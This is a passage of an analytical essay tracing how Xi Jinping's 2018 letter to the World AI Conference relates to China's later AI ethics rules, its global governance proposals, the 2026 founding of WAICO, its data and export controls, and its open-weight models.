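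The committee did not cite the letter. It wrote that AI was "profoundly changing our daily lives", but Xi used this stock phrase about technology in general. The aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable appears in the 2017 plan and in Xi's remarks to the Politburo, but not in the letter. The committee also used "human community with a shared future", which Xi had left out of the letter. The wording therefore gives no good reason to trace the principles to the letter.

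In September 2021 the same committee issued more detailed ethical norms, also voluntary, which include a person's right to refuse an AI service or stop using it at any time. The first real procedure came in December 2023, when trial measures on ethics review took effect. Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must now set up a review committee, and some projects, such as algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, need a second review by outside experts. In July 2026 China also released an action plan on international AI ethics governance, which CCTV described as calling for ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life.

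### The state's own use of AI

The rules most relevant to government are those for courts and government offices, which are fewer than the rules for companies. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but may not decide cases in their place, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. In guidelines issued in October 2025, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission told government departments to treat large AI models as assistants and to guard against false output.

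These rules make the state's use of AI more careful, but the bodies that issued them want to expand that use. The same court had spent years promoting "smart courts", and Liu Yanhong's *Practical Application and Prospects of AI Technology* describes the "remarkable progress" this brought to litigation, trials and the enforcement of judgments. This fits the letter, in which Xi named government as both a source of new issues and a beneficiary of AI, but it does not show that either document followed from the letter.

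### Did China's AI governance begin with the letter?

The order of events could suggest that Xi's letter influenced China's later AI principles and rules. Xi named law and ethics in September 2018, the first national principles followed in June 2019, and binding rules came later. His list may also have made officials more willing to work on these subjects.

But the 2017 plan already covered the same areas and called for the first ethical norms by 2020. The 2019 principles met that deadline, so they would probably have appeared around then even if Xi had never written to the conference.

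Some rules are also older than the letter. In April 2018 three ministries issued trial rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads, which Liu mentions in his article. On 31 August 2018, seventeen days before the letter, the legislature passed the E-Commerce Law, which requires online shops that tailor search results to a customer to offer untailored results as well. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms extended a similar requirement to other online services.

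At most, the letter could have encouraged work that was already under way. The Politburo session is more likely to have done so, because Xi explicitly asked there for research on AI's legal and ethical problems and for laws and ethical standards to deal with them.

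## The offer to develop AI together with other countries

Xi offered to work with other countries to promote development, protect security and share results. The offer covered technology exchange, data sharing and application markets. He did not say which countries he had in mind, how much it would cost or who would pay.

Technology exchange can mean anything from a joint research paper to the sale of a patent. Data sharing matters because AI systems learn from examples. Software that reads X-rays, for instance, tends to work better when it is trained on images from patients in many countries. "Application markets" (yingyong shichang, 应用市场) are the markets for AI products, and Xi may have meant foreign companies selling in China, Chinese companies selling abroad, or both.

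All of this is cooperation on products and research. Xi also invited cooperation on rules, but less directly, when he wrote that countries needed to work together to explore new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government. Exploring these issues together falls well short of agreeing on rules, and his three-part offer did not mention joint governance. Countries can also cooperate in one of these ways without the other. A country can buy Chinese AI without accepting China's views on regulation, and two governments can agree on a safety standard while refusing to sell each other chips.

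### How foreigners heard the offer in 2018

Within a day of the opening ceremony, the United States announced tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese goods, and China answered with tariffs on $60 billion of American goods. Liu He, who spoke at the ceremony, was also China's chief negotiator in the trade dispute. He asked countries to behave as members of a "global village" and to jointly deal with the harm new technology can do, according to Dai's *China urges AI elites to unite in 'global village'* in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Liu also encouraged companies from around the world to take part in China's "immense market".

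SHEITC's summary of the speech suggests that China hoped to gain scientific knowledge in return. Liu said that Chinese AI had grown out of demand and new business models, and that the country now had to strengthen basic research, infrastructure and training.

Bloomberg's *China Calls for Borderless Research to Promote AI Development* (2018) contrasted Liu's tone with the "aggressive" 2017 AI plan and linked this "softer approach" to the American penalties on ZTE, which had exposed China's dependence on US technology. This plausibly explains Liu's speech, but it explains Xi's letter less well, because Xi had already used a longer version of the three-part offer in December 2017, about four months before the ZTE ban. The ban may have given Chinese leaders a new reason to talk about cooperation, but Xi's remarks to the Politburo six weeks after the letter showed that they still aimed to lead.

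Bloomberg gave the letter one sentence, which said that Liu's comments echoed Xi's offer. Dai's report also focused on Liu. Biometric Update's *Artificial intelligence community seeks international collaboration at industry conference* mentioned Xi only briefly, alongside industry leaders who wanted collaboration. China Daily's report, by contrast, led with the letter, and USITO was one of the few foreign organisations to cover it in its own right. Foreign journalists had good reason to prefer Liu, who attended the conference and was negotiating with Washington.

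American companies responded more to the market than to the diplomacy. Microsoft and Amazon announced new research labs in Shanghai, and Google sponsored the conference, although its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined an invitation. Biometric Update also cited a Reuters warning that censorship and local data storage rules, which had both grown stricter over the previous two years, could keep foreign companies out.

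### From cooperation to global governance

Xi reused some of the letter's language the following spring. In May 2019 he wrote to the big data fair in Guiyang that countries should cooperate to handle legal, security and governance challenges, according to China Services Info's *Xi envisions cooperation on big data development*. A year earlier, he had written to the same fair about data security and cyberspace governance. The 2019 list is much closer to the AI letter's, so his drafters may well have borrowed from it.

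The larger change came in October 2023, when Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In this non-binding statement of principles, China calls for equal rights for all countries to develop AI, more say for developing countries, and talks on an international AI institution within the United Nations. China also objects to exclusive groups and to the use of technological monopolies to disrupt AI supply chains. That objection was clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

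WAIC then became the place where China launched such proposals. Lea Thome traces this change in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In July 2024 the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration, whose signatories agreed to promote AI development, maintain safety, build a governance system, involve the public and improve people's quality of life. Xi's three-part offer also includes development and safety, as would almost any government's statement on AI.

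Li Qiang, by then premier, proposed WAICO at the opening of the 2025 conference on 26 July, with Shanghai as its provisional seat, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). China also released a 13-point action plan there, covering subjects from AI infrastructure to norms for its use.

That September, Xi wrote to an expo in Chongqing that AI should be "an international public good that benefits humanity". According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's translation, he said that China was ready to cooperate widely with other countries and to coordinate more closely on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Taken literally, he was promising more than he had in 2018, because a public good is open to everyone, while an owner who shares something can choose who receives it. He did not, however, commit China to giving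 anyone a particular technology. Unlike the 2018 offer, this one explicitly included rules and standards.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing, and Xi announced the organisation's creation at the conference the next day. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

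WAICO's founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African countries. No major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) joined on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua and other media.

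WAICO has only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Its aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states.

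It is less clear whether WAICO could make binding rules. In a 2026 commentary on the agreement, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, suggests that it could adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. He asks whether the United Nations could then leave WAICO out of its own talks on AI.

For now, WAICO looks more like a channel for aid and technology than a regulator. China became the first country to ratify the agreement to set it up when the standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026. The same session ended without an AI law for China itself. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman was still promising to get the organisation running, and said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in developing countries.

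### The letter and the 2026 speech compared

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in 2026. Xinhua published his keynote speech in English as *Full text* (2026).

| Subject | Letter, September 2018 | Speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | "New impetus" for the economy | "New engine" of world growth |
| Shared aims | Promote development, protect security, share results | "Shared prosperity and common security" |
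| Means | Technology exchange, data sharing, application markets | Open source, training, application centres |
| Employment | One of five problem areas | Missing |
| Governance | How government does its work | A global system for governing AI |
| Developing countries | Not singled out | The "Global South" needs help to catch up |
| United Nations | Missing | Has an "important role" |
| Human control | Missing | AI must always stay under it |
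| National security | Not mentioned separately | Countries should not overstretch the concept |

Because the speech is many times longer than the letter, Xi's omissions are more informative than his additions. The Chinese text of the speech does not contain the three-part offer, the offer to cooperate in application markets, or the ordinary words for "data" and "employment". Xi still paired an opportunity to seize with challenges to meet together, and he still wanted AI to benefit humankind, but he used these phrases so often that they do not link the speech to this letter in particular.

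Most of the additions reflect events since 2018. Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above others'. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), Ng and Chan of the Associated Press interpreted this as repeating China's complaint about American technology restrictions. The emphasis on the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, suits an organisation whose members are mostly from there.

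Specialists disagree about how much significance to give the passages on human control. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that they contain Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. But Arcesati doubts that they show concern about what AI safety researchers call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu says Chinese leaders paid little attention to the safety of the most capable models while China's own models lagged, and now need to address shared fears if they want to be credible abroad.

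Xi's promises were also more concrete than in 2018, when he set no numerical targets. Over five years, China is to give people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up application centres with six regional groups including the African Union, and bring a Chinese AI system for weather warnings into use in 30 countries. The courses amount to a modest total of about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

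### Xinhua's history of the offer

The day after the speech, Xinhua published a long feature on the opening ceremony, *President Xi Jinping attends the opening ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Its reporters quoted Xi's 2018 sentence on the five problem areas and the three-part offer, then went directly to the 2023 initiative. A reader would conclude that Xi had followed a consistent policy on global AI governance for eight years.

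This is a citation, the strongest of the three grades of evidence, but it comes from journalists at a state news agency, not from Xi. In his own account of China's contributions, Xi began with the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and did not mention the letter. Neither the initiative nor his September 2025 message to Chongqing names the letter.

Xinhua's reporters also quoted selectively, leaving out data sharing and the sentence on growth and city management, which Tan and the Shanghai press had used in 2018 to support AI development at home. By 2026 China was launching an international organisation, so the sentences on cooperation were more useful to quote.

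The letter could still have had some influence, since speechwriters normally check what a leader has already said on a subject and may have consulted it in 2023 or 2026. But nothing in the published record shows this, and the remaining similarities are too general to prove it. More likely, Xinhua put the history together afterwards, once WAICO gave it a reason to look for an early statement by Xi. Thome more modestly treats the letter as a sign that the central leadership backed the conference.

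### Does China share its data?

Data sharing has fared worst of any part of the offer. When Xi wrote the letter, the 2017 Cybersecurity Law already required operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and important data in China unless a security assessment cleared them to send it abroad. Two 2021 laws extended the controls to many more companies. Regulators loosened them in March 2024, for instance by exempting most companies that send non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year, but companies still need an official assessment to export "important data".

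The chair's statement from the 2026 conference, which Xinhua also published as *Full text* (2026), calls for data to be "manageable, controllable and traceable" so that it can flow securely. This is much more guarded than an offer to share.

It may be possible to let others use data without exporting it. Ran Guo, a contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, visited a "trusted data space" in Shanghai, where companies can build products from one another's data in a secure room and take away only the finished product. Even there, companies were reluctant to contribute their most valuable data. The United States is an obstacle too, because since 2025 it has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China.

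### Open models and closed chips

Sharing results has gone much better, largely because of open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can download, run and adapt it. People have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released its Kimi K3 model around the start of the 2026 conference and described it as the largest open-source model in the world. A university that cannot afford to train such a model can build on a downloaded copy, which neither the developer nor the Chinese government can take back.

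This is harder to credit to Xi's offer. He did not mention open source in 2018, and Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, found that commercial motives seemed to matter more to Chinese developers than political ones. Those motives can change, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in the DigiChina forum that the cost of training ever larger models gives companies a reason to stop releasing them for free.

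American chip controls limit what China can exchange. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign chips, and that Chinese labs still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, accessed through partners outside China. The controls support China's complaint that others have shut it out, but they cannot explain China's own restrictions on data and foreign internet services, many of which predate the controls.

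### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported the details in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

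Xi left open in 2018 whether China would share an advanced technology or keep it as an advantage, and the draft partly settles this. Foreigners could keep the models they already have and keep paying to use new ones, but the government would have more say over whether the underlying technology left the country. Of the three fields Xi named, the draft would harm technology exchange the most. The effect on open models depends on how officials use the simplified process, since "simplified" could describe either a quick formality or a slow review.

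These controls are not final. In the meantime, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A government can also have good reasons to control a dangerous technology, but China is now asking other countries to accept such reasons from Beijing while telling them not to define national security too broadly.

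### Sympathetic and sceptical readings

Kristy Loke, the researcher who described China's response to the ZTE case, gives the most sympathetic reading. Loke sees openness as a long-term strategy that goes beyond releasing model weights. In her reading, Chinese leaders think the gains from AI are large enough to share, and expect to profit by becoming an affordable and reliable supplier. Before the October draft, Loke expected narrow restrictions on misuse rather than a general ban on open models. The exemption for technology that is already public fits that forecast fairly well.

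Schaefer thinks the same open models give China an opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology. Schaefer also sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to push the Global South towards Chinese AI. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity above its political preferences. Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to reduce its reliance on Chinese ones. Beijing is unlikely to welcome that project, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

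Graylin's view falls between these two: China's intent is competitive, but WAICO's programme closely matches the United Nations' aims for developing countries. This is the most convincing of the three readings, because self-interest and useful help often go together. A ministry in a poor country may benefit greatly from a free Chinese model and still come to depend on Chinese engineers to maintain it. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) recognised the appeal of China's position but did not endorse its motive, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

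Graylin and Schaefer also suggest ways to tell whether WAICO is becoming more than a Chinese project. Graylin would watch for its first substantive work programme and for any interest in observer status from a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign up. None of the eight countries that joined at the end of July belongs to the OECD.
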